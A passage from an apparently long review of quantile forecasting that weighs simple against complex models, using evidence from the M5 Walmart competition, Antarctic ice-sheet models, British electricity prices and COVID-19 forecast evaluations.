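A complex model's results can also depend heavily on the period. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) re-examined a stock-market model by Kelly and colleagues, who claim that adding parameters improves forecasts. Guo and colleagues dispute that claim. The trading strategy based on the model earned about 4% a month over the full sample, but 0.5% a month in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. A smoother version of the model varied less, but its average return fell toward zero. An investor who had tested the original model only on 2005–2019 would have greatly overestimated its average return over the full sample.

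A simple model also fails if it ignores a known upcoming change. Suppose a neighbouring hospital will close for repairs next month and send the ward about six extra patients. The 0.8 quantile of past demand is still 17 beds, but the ward will need about 23. A planner can add the six by hand. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a similar practice, common among retailers, of forecasting sales with simple methods and relying on staff to adjust for promotions. These methods need little computing, but the adjustments take a lot of work. With a more complex model that uses data on promotions, staff might only have to handle exceptions.

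Adjusting by hand is also harder for a quantile than for an average. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, a response to a contest in forecasting Walmart's sales, Kolassa (2021) points out that promotions affect the variability of demand as well as its average. A manager who adds the expected extra sales to last month's 0.95 quantile will keep too small a safety margin if promotions also make sales less predictable.

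A simple model that relies on recent data therefore has the advantage when a change is new and unexpected. When similar changes have happened many times before, as with promotions and public holidays, a more complex model can learn their effect from past data.

### When a better forecast changes nothing

Kolassa doubts that more accurate forecasts make much difference to a supermarket's stock. Suppose a shop will sell three units of a product next week. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the shop has none left and can order only in packs of eight, it will order one pack with either forecast. If it already has six units, it will order none with either forecast.

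Such constraints are common. At one European retailer, Kolassa found that shops could order only 168 of 929 products (18%) singly. The most common pack size was 12, and some packs held 100. In a separate test on Walmart's sales, 73% to 90% of the 0.975 quantile forecasts from six simple methods were for six units or fewer. Two methods could therefore differ noticeably in pinball loss and still lead to nearly the same orders. Kolassa didn't simulate the orders, which would also have required delivery schedules.

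Accuracy still matters when the shop orders in packs, however. Suppose the shop orders a pack of eight whenever its stock is below the forecast, and its stock is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. Forecasts of 4 and 6 lead to different orders only when the shop has 4 or 5 units, because then only the forecast of 6 triggers an order. Averaged over all eight cases, the higher forecast adds two units, which is the difference between the forecasts. With packs, a forecast error changes the order less often, but by more units when it does. An unnecessary pack of tinned soup costs little, because the shop will sell it later, but the shop may have to throw away an unnecessary pack of fresh fish.

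The premise is more likely to hold where costs change little around the best choice, as on the hospital ward. If a complex model moved the estimate there from 17 beds to 18, the change would hardly matter, even if 18 were right.

Small gains still matter when the stakes are high or the volumes are large. Kolassa makes an exception for promotions, when the quantities can far exceed a pack, and notes that aviation spare parts are expensive and don't come in packs of eight. A retailer that makes a million forecasts a day would save about $3.7 million a year if a better model saved one cent on each.

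Those savings have to cover the model's cost. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* cites the forecaster Michael Gilliland's argument that machine learning's gains in an earlier contest were too small to justify its complexity and cost. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) supports an intermediate option, finding that retailers can choose from a much smaller set of traditional models and save computing time without losing accuracy.

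### Understanding a model and testing it

If the ward's 0.95 quantile is 28 beds, a planner can find the week it came from. If a burst pipe elsewhere in the hospital caused the demand, the planner can decide whether to keep that week in the records. Kolassa argues that large retailers need this ability too. A firm that makes millions of forecasts a day will get a few badly wrong, and someone will complain. If the forecaster can't explain what happened, users may lose trust in the whole system and start changing its forecasts or making their own. Shapley values, which divide a forecast among a model's inputs, can help explain machine-learning forecasts, but Kolassa considers them hard for non-experts to interpret.

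People can also trust a model because they don't understand it. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees read two research abstracts, one of which contained an irrelevant sentence with an equation. Overall, they judged the abstract with the equation to be better.

A model with few parameters can still be misunderstood. Green and Armstrong also cite a study that asked 90 economists at leading universities to interpret standard regression results. About two-thirds of their answers to three important questions were wrong. A hospital manager is unlikely to interpret a linear quantile regression more accurately.

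A critic might therefore prefer testing to understanding. People can believe a clear explanation that is false, but good results on new data show that a forecast works, even if no one can explain why. Guo and colleagues ran a test that doesn't require knowing how the stock-market model works. They trained the model on randomly resampled indicators that had lost any connection with returns, and it did not do significantly better when trained on the real ones.

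But the same case shows how tests can mislead. Earlier tests on past data had suggested that the model could time the market. Guo and colleagues found that its forecasts largely followed the historical average, which explained why it seemed to succeed before 1975 and failed afterwards. An investor needed that explanation as well as the test results to predict whether the success would last.

In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) write that forecasters frequently don't know why their own methods succeed. In the M4 competition, which preceded M5, only 17 of the 50 best entrants shared information about their approach. Alroomi and colleagues argue that without explanations others can test, nobody can judge how far a winning result applies elsewhere.

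Testing is the stronger basis for trust when outcomes arrive quickly and the quantile isn't extreme. A grocer can check a 0.9 quantile against thousands of sales within weeks. A bank would need years of results to check a 0.99 quantile, so it has to rely more on understanding the model. By inspecting the model, a risk manager may notice that it leaves out a crash in the housing market, but still can't tell whether its coverage is 99% or 98%.

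### Running a model often enough

The argument about speed comes from climate science. In a Penn State press release from September 2020, *Simpler models may be better for determining some climate risk*, the geoscientist Klaus Keller says that a simple model that quantifies risks better can be more useful to decision makers than a complex one that makes the relevant outcomes hard to sample. *Why simpler computer simulation models can be epistemically better for informing decisions* (Helgeson, Srikrishnan and colleagues, 2019), a draft paper whose co-authors include Keller and the philosopher Nancy Tuana, gives the full argument. *Philosophy of Science* published the final version in April 2021.

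They measure simplicity by how long a model takes to run, and compare four models of the Antarctic ice sheet, whose melting could raise sea levels. The simplest, DAIS, treats the ice as half a spheroid resting on a cone of land. BRICK adds ocean warming and other sources of sea-level rise. PSU3D divides the ice into 10-kilometre squares, and CESM simulates the global atmosphere and oceans. To check the models against ancient climate data, researchers must simulate 240,000 years. The last column is based on 400,000 hours of processor time, a routine allocation for US government-funded research in 2019.

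| Model | Approximate time for one run | Runs in 400,000 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DAIS | 0.06 seconds | 24 billion |
| BRICK | 6 seconds | 240 million |
| PSU3D | 17 days | 960 |
| CESM | 3,800 years | None |

The number of runs determines what researchers can learn about the model's uncertain parameters, such as how fast the ice flows. With fewer than about 100 runs, they can adjust the parameters by hand until they find one good combination. With several hundred to a few thousand, they can sort combinations into plausible and implausible. They usually need tens of thousands to millions of runs to give every combination a probability. On this budget, they could assign those probabilities with BRICK, but could barely sort the combinations with PSU3D.

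Researchers then run the model forward with many plausible combinations to see how often extreme outcomes occur. Suppose they want to know whether the chance of a flood is 8 or 13 in 10,000. In 1,000 simulated outcomes, they would expect about one flood in either case. In 100,000, they would expect 80 or 130, which are far enough apart that they could probably tell which chance is right.

That difference comes from a study of New Orleans that Helgeson and colleagues describe. The researchers used BRICK to find the most economical height for one of the city's levee rings under high greenhouse gas emissions. They then added to the model a poorly understood process that could make the ice sheet shrink faster. The yearly chance of water overtopping the levee rose from 8 to 13 in 10,000, which added $175 million to the expected flood damage by 2100. A levee 25 centimetres higher would have saved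 an estimated $53 million after paying for the extra height. An increase of 0.05 percentage points was therefore enough to justify a higher levee, though a change that small might not matter to a supermarket.

The same study also supports the main objection to the premise. If BRICK had left out the faster melting, researchers could have run it a billion times and obtained a very precise estimate of 8 in 10,000. If the faster melting is real, that estimate is wrong, and more runs would not have revealed the mistake. One of the papers that Helgeson and colleagues cite for this process used the slow PSU3D model, so the fast model was useful partly because scientists had studied the ice in more detail with a slow one. Helgeson and colleagues accept that complex models may behave more like the real world. They argue only that a model for decisions about risk also has to show how uncertain its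 results are.

The premise is weaker for most of the quantile models a hospital or shop would consider, because a trained boosted-tree model can usually produce a forecast in a fraction of a second. Speed matters more when a forecaster has to refit a model thousands of times to see how it would have performed in the past. BRICK is simple only in that it runs fast. A method that assigns probabilities to millions of parameter combinations would fail Green and Armstrong's test of simplicity, because few users could explain it.

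### The wider case for simplicity

Green and Armstrong make the strongest general claim for simple forecasting. They reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. In 81 of these (84%), the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average. Green and Armstrong conclude that users should always be able to understand a forecasting method, and that those who favour complexity should have to prove its value.

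Green and Armstrong acknowledge that they rated complexity themselves and that the ratings are crude, that they don't claim to have found every relevant study, and that some neural network researchers disagreed with how the review treated their paper's results. The review also counts "similar" results in favour of simplicity, which is fair only if complexity has other disadvantages. Most of the comparisons it describes concern point forecasts, so they provide little evidence about high quantiles. The advantage of simple methods also shrank over three successive forecasting competitions. By Green and Armstrong's own calculation, the best simple methods reduced error relative to the complex ones by 34%, then 27%, then nearly 1%.

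*Forecasting* notes that the results of the later M4 competition tended to favour more complex methods. Alroomi and colleagues cite machine learning's win in M5 as evidence against Green and Armstrong's claim that "complexity harms accuracy" whatever the method. They also asked 73 forecasting experts why machine learning had won, but only 17 replied. The most common explanation was the particular dataset, and some credited learning across series.

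Brighton and Gigerenzer make the more careful claim that many researchers have a "bias bias", a habit of worrying about a model's bias while ignoring its variance. One of their examples is how businesses decide which customers are still active. A standard statistical model estimates each customer's buying and dropout rates, while experienced managers use a rule such as "inactive after nine months without a purchase". In a study of three businesses, the managers' rules correctly classified 83% of clothing customers, 77% of airline customers and 77% of music customers, compared with 75%, 74% and 77% for the statistical model.

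Another of their examples shows that variance doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. They tested rules that use clues, such as whether a city has an airport, to guess which of two German cities has more people. A rule called take-the-best checks the clues in order of reliability and chooses a city using the first clue that differs between the two. It beat a neural network, decision trees and other methods at nearly all sample sizes. It also beat a version of itself that recalculated each clue's reliability after using the earlier ones. Both versions had the same form and number of parameters, but the extra calculation made the second more sensitive to the sample.

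Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, object that ignoring information is never the best solution. They tested take-the-best on pairs of houses, predicting which had sold for more. It beat linear regression with 20 training comparisons but lost with 100. They then built a range of models between ordinary regression and a rule that counts every clue equally. On all 20 datasets, the best model was between the two, using all the information but giving it less weight than regression does. Giving the Monday estimate a quarter of the weight follows the same idea.

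The objection is convincing in principle, but their comparison gave the intermediate models an advantage. They tried 21 degrees of shrinkage and picked the best using the test results, whereas a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the results. A rule with nothing to adjust avoids that choice. Both sides also studied only choices between two options, so neither tested a 0.95 quantile.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Brighton and Gigerenzer treat averaging several forecasts as adding complexity, though they accept that it can reduce variance. Green and Armstrong call averaging simple because users can understand it. The definition matters for an average of five neural networks, for example, because users could explain the averaging but not the individual forecasts.

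### When the argument goes through

The case that a simple model is more accurate is strongest when there are few relevant records, no related series to learn from and no inputs that reliably predict demand. These conditions hold for the ward with 20 weeks of data, but not for a supermarket chain with years of sales, thousands of similar products and a calendar of promotions.

In practice, a simple quantile model can be preferable even when it is less accurate, but only if the better forecasts would save less than it costs to build, check and explain the complex model. Planners can estimate those savings by running both models on the same past weeks and comparing the cost of the decisions each would have led to. They should use weeks that neither model was trained on, and the quantile level they will act on.

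Neither case holds if the model leaves out whatever causes the extreme outcomes and nobody corrects for the omission. A levee planner may need a fast model to estimate rare floods, but that model has to include the possibility that the ice melts faster. If the planner can't add that process to the fast model, they need a more complex model or a wider safety margin.

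## Tests on retail sales and electricity prices

Complex models have their best chance of beating simple ones in supermarkets, which have years of daily sales for thousands of related products, and in electricity markets, where traders have forecasts of the next day's wind and demand. In the largest retail test, simple quantile methods came fairly close to the best entries for single products in single shops, but not for the chain's total sales. In a British test, quantiles of past electricity prices were poor forecasts.

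### The M5 competition

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales. Entrants received 1,941 days of records for 3,049 products in ten shops and had to forecast each of the next 28 days. Of the series, 30,490 were sales of one product in one shop, and the rest were totals, such as a department's sales in one state or the sales of all products in all shops. For each series and day, entrants gave nine quantiles: the median and the ends of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. About 900 teams took part between March and June 2020.

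The organisers used a scaled version of the pinball loss, so that they could compare busy and quiet products:

scaled pinball loss = average pinball loss over the 28 days / average size of past day-to-day changes in sales.

If a product's sales usually change by two units from one day to the next, a forecast with an average pinball loss of 0.6 scores 0.3. Lower scores are better. Products with more revenue had more weight.

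The overall score weighted 12 levels of aggregation equally, so the nine most aggregated levels made up three-quarters of it, although they contain only 154 series. The level of one product in one shop, which a shop needs for restocking its shelves, made up a twelfth.

The winning team scored 0.154 and the runner-up 0.159. ARIMA was the best of the organisers' benchmarks, according to Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*. Its average score was about 0.205, so the winner's loss was a quarter lower. (The ARIMA figure follows from the margins in de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*.)

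The winner relied heavily on gradient-boosted trees, as did many other leading teams. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Forecasting with trees* that none of the top teams reported changing the standard boosting software. The teams worked instead on the inputs, the settings, which past weeks to test on, and how to combine several models. To get quantiles, they either derived them from past forecast errors or trained the trees to minimise the pinball loss.

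### The best forecasts for one product in one shop

The team with the best score for single products in single shops, de Rezende and colleagues, came sixth overall and used no machine learning. Their statistical model tracks a sales level for each product in each shop and simulates the coming days one at a time:

1. Multiply the current level by a factor for that day, which reflects the weekday, the month, the day of the month and events such as Easter. The result is the expected sales.
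2. Draw a sales figure at random from a negative binomial distribution with that mean. This is a distribution for counts that vary more than pure chance would make them.
3. Update the level: new level = α × (sales / factor) + (1 − α) × old level.

Suppose the level is 4 units and the Saturday factor is 1.3, so the model predicts sales of 5.2 units. If the shop sells 8 units and α is 0.1, the new level is 0.1 × 8/1.3 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. The team simulated 10,000 sequences of 28 days for each product and read the quantiles from them.

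The model has only three fitted parameters per series, and an analyst can explain what each one does. But it is more complex than a sorted list. The team used experience in supply chains to choose the daily factors, which included the days when each state paid out food assistance. They calculated these factors from the sales of a shop's whole department, so the model learned across products.

After the contest, Ziel got a similar result with penalised linear models that used recent sales, weekdays, and averages over related products and shops. Choosing the best-fitting distribution for each group of products reduced the loss by more than 10% relative to ARIMA, compared with about 12% for the best entries at this level. The models did not use prices or holidays.

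### Kolassa's re-run with simple benchmarks

Kolassa objected that the organisers' benchmarks assumed normally distributed errors, although a shop can't sell 2.3 units or a negative number. He repeated the test with methods suited to counts, fitting each series separately. The simplest method took quantiles of all past sales, and another took separate quantiles for each weekday. The others fitted standard count distributions to the whole history.

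| Method | One product, one shop | All sales combined | Average of 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Rezende and colleagues | 0.264 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| ARIMA | about 0.303 | about 0.159 | about 0.205 |
| Past quantiles by weekday | 0.310 | 0.507 | 0.428 |
| Past quantiles, all days | 0.312 | 0.501 | 0.443 |
| Poisson | 0.360 | 1.074 | 0.813 |
| Negative binomial type | 0.349 | 3.034 | 1.872 |

The best entry's loss was 84% lower than that of past quantiles by weekday for Walmart's total sales, but only 15% lower for sales of one product in one shop. Total sales follow trends and seasons closely enough for a good model to predict them within a narrow range, while quantiles of more than five years of sales mix old levels with new ones. Daily sales of one product in one shop vary mostly by chance, and about 68% of them are zero, so a better model can improve less on past quantiles.

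The Poisson model failed on the totals for a different reason. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so for a total of 10,000 units a day it implies a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the mean. Real totals differ by much more than that between a Tuesday and a Saturday. For a product that sells one unit a day, the implied standard deviation is 1, which is more realistic.

The negative binomial method's score of 1.872 is weak evidence against that distribution. Kolassa suspected numerical problems in fitting it to high volumes but did not investigate further, and de Rezende and colleagues got the best product-level score using the same distribution with a changing mean.

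Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA appeared to do better than his count methods even for single products. He judged this from a chart, but the figures in the table support it, with ARIMA about 2% better than past quantiles by weekday. He suggested that following recent changes in sales may matter more than treating sales as counts. His past quantiles were a crude version of the method because they gave a day five years ago as much weight as yesterday. With a shorter record, they might have done as well as ARIMA.

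### Simple quantiles inside complex entries

One of the leading machine-learning teams relied on past quantiles at this level. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes the third-place entry, which combined boosted trees and neural networks, using about 80 inputs, to get a point forecast. The team treated this forecast as the median and multiplied it by fixed factors to get the other quantiles. The 0.975 quantile was 1.078 times the median for total sales and 3.548 times the median for one product in one shop.

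For single products, Nasios and Vogklis gave the resulting quantiles only 20% of the weight. Quantiles of daily sales over the last 28 days got about 45%, quantiles over the last year about 25%, and quantiles based on weekly sales 10%. They say this correction moved them up to a prize-winning place. They chose the weights using only the last 28 days of the training data, so the exact split may not suit other shops or seasons. Still, even with a strong machine-learning forecast, they scored best when they took most of the product-level spread from sorted past sales.

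Januschowski and colleagues tried another combination after the contest. They took forecasts from the model that won M5's separate point-forecast track and grouped past days for which it had predicted nearly the same sales. If the model predicts three units for tomorrow, the 0.9 quantile forecast is the 0.9 quantile of actual sales on past days for which it also predicted about three.

Averaged over the nine levels, this method's loss for single products was 0.356 (on a different scale from the scores above). The top five teams' losses ranged from 0.336 to 0.361, so it would have ranked among them. But it did worse than all five at the 0.975 and 0.995 levels, where its loss was 20% and 57% higher than the winner's. Grouping by the point forecast treats two products with the same expected sales as equally variable, which may explain why the method did worst at the high levels shops need for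 setting safety stock.

Complex models also carried the risk of a poorly chosen setting. In the same comparison, the neural network DeepAR had a loss of 0.440 with its default settings, 27% higher than the 0.347 it had after Januschowski and colleagues changed one setting, the assumed distribution of sales.

### The separate point-forecast contest

In M5's other track, each team submitted 30,490 point forecasts, one for each product in each shop, according to *M5 accuracy competition*. Kolassa notes that only 7.5% of the teams beat exponential smoothing, a simple benchmark that forecast each product separately and added the results. The winner had a lower squared error than this benchmark on 58.5% of the series.

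This figure is weak evidence about quantile forecasts, and it may overstate how hard the benchmark was to beat, because some teams may have lost interest after one attempt. Walmart also keeps its prices low all year and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with a simple method. Kolassa expects more complex methods to do clearly better than simple ones at retailers that rely on promotions.

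### What the retail scores leave open

The M5 ranking depends partly on the score. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) re-examines the 50 best entries using the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. The logarithmic score favoured entries with wide distributions, and the CRPS favoured entries with narrow ones. A retailer who fears a few badly wrong forecasts might therefore prefer a different entry from a retailer who cares about average performance.

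The results also date from 2020. It would be hard to compare a pretrained time-series model fairly with the M5 entries today, because the sales have been public for years and the model's training data may include the test weeks. A fair test would need sales recorded after the model's training ended.

None of these M5 comparisons measured how much money the forecasts would have cost or saved a shop. When products come in packs, different forecasts can lead to the same order, so a 15% lower pinball loss might save a shop very little.

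Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculated profits in a simulation in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*. A seller orders stock three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, at increasing cost. Two forecasters have practically identical CRPS at every stage. One starts too high or too low and gradually approaches the true value, while the other swings between too high and too low.

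Over 10,000 periods, the steadier forecasts earned 0.8% to 3.5% more, depending on the profit margin and the ordering strategy. When the seller waited and ordered only once, both sets of forecasts earned the same profit. The example is artificial, but it shows how two forecasts with the same score can differ in value to a business that revises its plans. Quantiles of a long sales history barely change from day to day, so they might be worth more to such a business than less steady forecasts with the same score.

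### British electricity prices in 2025

In Britain's day-ahead electricity auction, generators, retailers and battery owners bid for each hour of the following day before they know how windy it will be or how much power people will use. Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared forecasts of the resulting hourly prices in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026). They developed the models on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on all 8,759 hours of 2025, using only information available before the 09:20 deadline.

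The simplest method took the quantiles of prices at the same hour over the previous 364 days. Linear quantile regression used up to 31 inputs, including forecasts of wind and demand, gas prices and recent electricity prices. Each regression was simple, but the method needed 264 of them, one for each combination of the 24 hours and 11 quantile levels.

The other methods were more complex. A standard benchmark called LEAR-QRA combined three large linear models. A quantile regression forest grew 500 decision trees, found past hours that followed the same branches as the hour being forecast, and took quantiles of their prices. This works like the ward's sorted list, with the trees determining which past cases are comparable. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Agrawal and O'Sullivan also combined LEAR-QRA,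 the forest and the LSTM by quantile regression averaging.

The table gives CRPS, interval width and the pinball loss at the 0.95 level in pounds per megawatt-hour. The last column shows the number of hours in which the price was above £200 and fell inside the 90% interval.

| Method | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Loss at 0.95 level | Hours above £200 covered, of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
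| Past quantiles by hour | 15.55 | 86.4% | 92.7 | 3.85 | 0 |
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 36.8 | 2.06 | 4 |
| LEAR-QRA | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 1.70 | 3 |
| Quantile forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 1.22 | 37 |
| LSTM network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 1.39 | 6 |
| Three-model combination | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 1.15 | 34 |

Past quantiles did far worse than any other method because they did not use the next day's conditions, so a calm, cold evening and a windy, mild one got almost the same forecast. Linear quantile regression achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement in CRPS between the simplest method and the best. Much of that gain came from the inputs. Removing the wind forecasts raised the pinball loss of the linear model by 27% and that of the forest by 38%.

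A straight line describes high prices poorly, however. An extra gigawatt of demand left after wind and solar changes the price little when that demand is low, but can change it sharply when power stations are close to their limits. In the 2023–24 data, prices were above £150 in 40% of hours with at least 30 gigawatts of remaining demand, compared with under 4% of all hours.

### The network that missed the price spikes

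The forest's 90% intervals covered 37 of the 52 hours with prices above £200, while the network's covered only 6. The network looked slightly better on average scores, with a 4.4% lower CRPS and narrower intervals, but the CRPS difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

Agrawal and O'Sullivan offer a plausible explanation. The forest's quantiles are prices that occurred in similar hours, so a past spike stays in the forecast at full size. The network learns a smooth relationship from two years in which spikes were rare, so its high quantiles fall back towards ordinary prices. But the forest can't forecast a price above the highest in its records. The maximum was £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025, so the forest could not have covered the first price above £430.

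The last column can mislead because it includes only the 52 most expensive hours, which were selected by their outcome. Prices should exceed a correct 0.95 quantile in about 5% of hours, or 438 in the year. Those hours could include all 52 spikes, so a forecast with perfect overall coverage might cover none of them. Low coverage of spikes therefore shows that a forecast failed to predict when they would occur, but its probabilities could still be right overall. A forecaster could also cover every spike by always setting a very high upper limit.

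The pinball loss at the 0.95 level avoids both problems, because it uses every hour and penalises limits that are too high. The network's loss on this measure was 14% higher than the forest's, so the forest's advantage is probably real, but smaller than 37 hours against 6 suggests. The evidence is also weaker than 52 separate cases would be, because spikes cluster. Thirteen hours above £150 came in the week of 2 to 8 January.

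### Correcting one model or combining several

Agrawal and O'Sullivan first tried to fix the network's intervals with a conformal correction based on errors from the previous 60 days. The correction raised coverage of the 80% interval from 77.8% to 80.1%, and of the 90% interval from 89.5% to 90.0%. But the corrected 90% interval covered only 10 of the 52 spikes, and its interval score was slightly worse.

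This happened because the correction moved the upper limit by the same amount in every hour. It widened the intervals by an average of £1.60, which is unnecessary at 3 a.m. on a windy night and too small to help when the price reaches £400. A correction based on errors from similar hours might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

Combining models worked much better. Agrawal and O'Sullivan re-estimated the models' weights every week, and the network got more weight than the forest near the median but less in both tails. The combination covered 34 spikes with intervals almost as narrow as the network's. Adding LEAR-QRA to the other two models lowered the CRPS by 1.8% but did not change the coverage of spikes.

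The study measured forecast scores, not profits. It comes closest to measuring a financial effect in an example of a trader with a fixed position of 10 megawatt-hours in one hour. Compared with the network's median forecast, the combination's would reduce the average error in the position's estimated value by £6.30. That error becomes a loss only if the trader acts on the estimate. A battery owner's profit also depends on the order of high and low prices over the day, which separate hourly quantiles don't show.

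### Simple quantiles as inputs to a price forecast

A trader who needs only a point forecast of the price can still benefit from quantile forecasts of the factors that drive it. Uniejewski and Ziel (2025) illustrate this with a stylised example in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*. If demand after wind and solar is exactly 30 gigawatts, the price is €92. If 30 gigawatts is only the centre of a range, the average price is about €122, because an unexpected shortage of power raises the price more than an equal surplus lowers it.

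They tested the idea on German data from 2015 to 2023. They turned published point forecasts of demand, wind and solar power into quantiles, partly by adding quantiles of the past 364 days' errors, and used these as extra inputs to linear price models. The best of many versions reduced the root mean square error of the price forecasts by 13%, so a trader who had to choose a version in advance should expect a smaller reduction. The most extreme quantiles were the most influential. Like the British study, this one reports forecast errors, not the cost of decisions.

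### Rankings from other years and markets

The British ranking comes from one year, and an earlier study of the same market ranked the models differently. Agakishiev and colleagues, as reported by Agrawal and O'Sullivan, tested forecasts over 196 days in 2022. Their LSTM network had a CRPS of 16.78, compared with 10.95 for penalised linear quantile regression. This fits the argument that flexible models perform worse when conditions change, since prices in 2022 were unusually turbulent, but the two studies also used different inputs and network designs.

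A quantile forest also performed well at high quantiles in tests by Cornell and colleagues on South Australian prices from 2018–21. It had the lowest pinball loss at levels from 0.90 to 0.975, although outcomes fell outside every model's intervals too often. There is less evidence for choosing between a neural network and linear quantile regression, so a trader would have to compare them on recent prices in the relevant market, at the quantile level that the trades depend on.

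## Tests on epidemics, bank losses and economic growth

Health departments, banks and central banks may see only a few crises in a decade, each different from the last, whereas a supermarket chain records thousands of sales a day. These institutions also care most about the worst outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a flat forecast with wide intervals beat many elaborate models, but not a combination of them. For bank losses, the simplest method reacts too slowly in a crisis, and a small volatility model mostly corrects this. For economic growth and related series, linear quantile regression and volatility models usually do about equally well.

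### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline repeats the latest week's count and bases its spread on past weekly changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compares this baseline with 27 other sets of forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 US states. The forecasts covered 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021 and were made one to four weeks ahead.

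After adjusting for how hard each team's weeks and places were to forecast, Cramer and colleagues found that 18 of the 27 models had a lower weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline. The best single model's WIS was 37% lower, but three of the 18 had scores only 1% or 2% lower. The worst model's WIS was more than three times the baseline's.

The baseline was harder to beat at short horizons:

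| Horizon | Baseline's average WIS | Lowest average WIS | Forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 24.9 (30% lower) | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 39.9 (43% lower) | 19 |

Weekly deaths usually change little from one week to the next, so repeating the latest number as the forecast works fairly well one week ahead. Over four weeks, a rising or falling trend can move deaths far from that number.

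The baseline's largest errors tended to follow reporting problems. If a state added a backlog of old deaths to one week's total, the baseline forecast the same inflated number for each of the next four weeks. Most other models avoided this mistake, and a person checking the baseline by hand could have too.

### Why the baseline did better on cases

Forecasts of new cases did much worse against the same kind of baseline. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. Only seven of 22 sets of forecasts beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the whole country.

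Lopez and colleagues point out that forecasters of deaths had an early warning, because cases rise before deaths do. Ordinary health statistics give no similar warning of cases. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, every model of cases beat a flat baseline on average, including a simple one that predicted from recent values alone. But the best improvement was only about 20%, and it shrank to about 10% at the longest horizons, whereas models of deaths gained most at long horizons. The lack of an early warning for cases may also explain this difference.

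The case forecasts were also overconfident. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23% for some teams. Only one team, LNQ, had coverage of at least 90% at the national, state and county levels, and it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline beat most teams while cases were rising or falling, even though it always predicted no change. It did so only because its intervals were wider. Suppose a state has 100 cases this week. A model correctly expects a rise and gives a 95% interval of 110 to 130 for next month, while the baseline gives 40 to 160. The interval score adds 40 points for each case outside a 95% interval:

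| Cases next month | Model's score (110 to 130) | Baseline's score (40 to 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 120 |
| 200 | 20 + 40 × 70 = 2,820 | 120 + 40 × 40 = 1,720 |

The model predicted the direction correctly in both cases, but it scores 1,100 points worse than the baseline in a surge and only 100 points better in an ordinary month. It would therefore beat the baseline overall only if there were more than 11 ordinary months for every surge. The best remedy would be a model that predicts the rise and has wide enough intervals.

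### Missed turning points

Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Cramer and colleagues looked closely at several severe waves and found that even the Hub's combined forecast had 95% intervals that covered less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, its intervals covered at least 95% of outcomes but were very wide.

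Case forecasts were even less reliable. Coverage of their 95% intervals fell below 50% while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. Teams predicted an increase most often for weeks when cases were peaking, so many recognised the rise only as it was about to end.

According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the organisers responded in September 2021 by limiting the Hub's main combined forecast to one week ahead for cases and two weeks ahead for hospitalizations, because longer forecasts were unreliable. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the 95% intervals missed the outcome in most places at every horizon.

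These failures matter, but ranking models only on turning points would be misleading. Cramer and colleagues note that such a ranking would leave out the weeks without dramatic changes, so it could favour a model that constantly predicts them.

### How the choice of baseline changes the result

Beating a baseline is less impressive if the baseline is easy to beat. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, which covers 32 countries, acknowledges that the right baseline for an epidemic isn't obvious and that the choice affects the scores. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* therefore uses three baselines of differing complexity.

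In the US, 18 of the 27 sets of forecasts of deaths beat the Hub's flat baseline. Only 12 would have beaten a simple model whose WIS was 20% lower than the baseline's. The 20% is hypothetical for deaths, but it is about the largest gain that the study of auxiliary indicators found.

A baseline also has to suit the disease. The CDC's influenza forecasting project, FluSight, uses the same kind of flat baseline as the COVID-19 Hub, according to *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*. Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters could also compare their models with the distribution of observations from the same time of year in past seasons, which was not possible for COVID-19 in 2020 because it had no past seasons.

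### A median of many complex models

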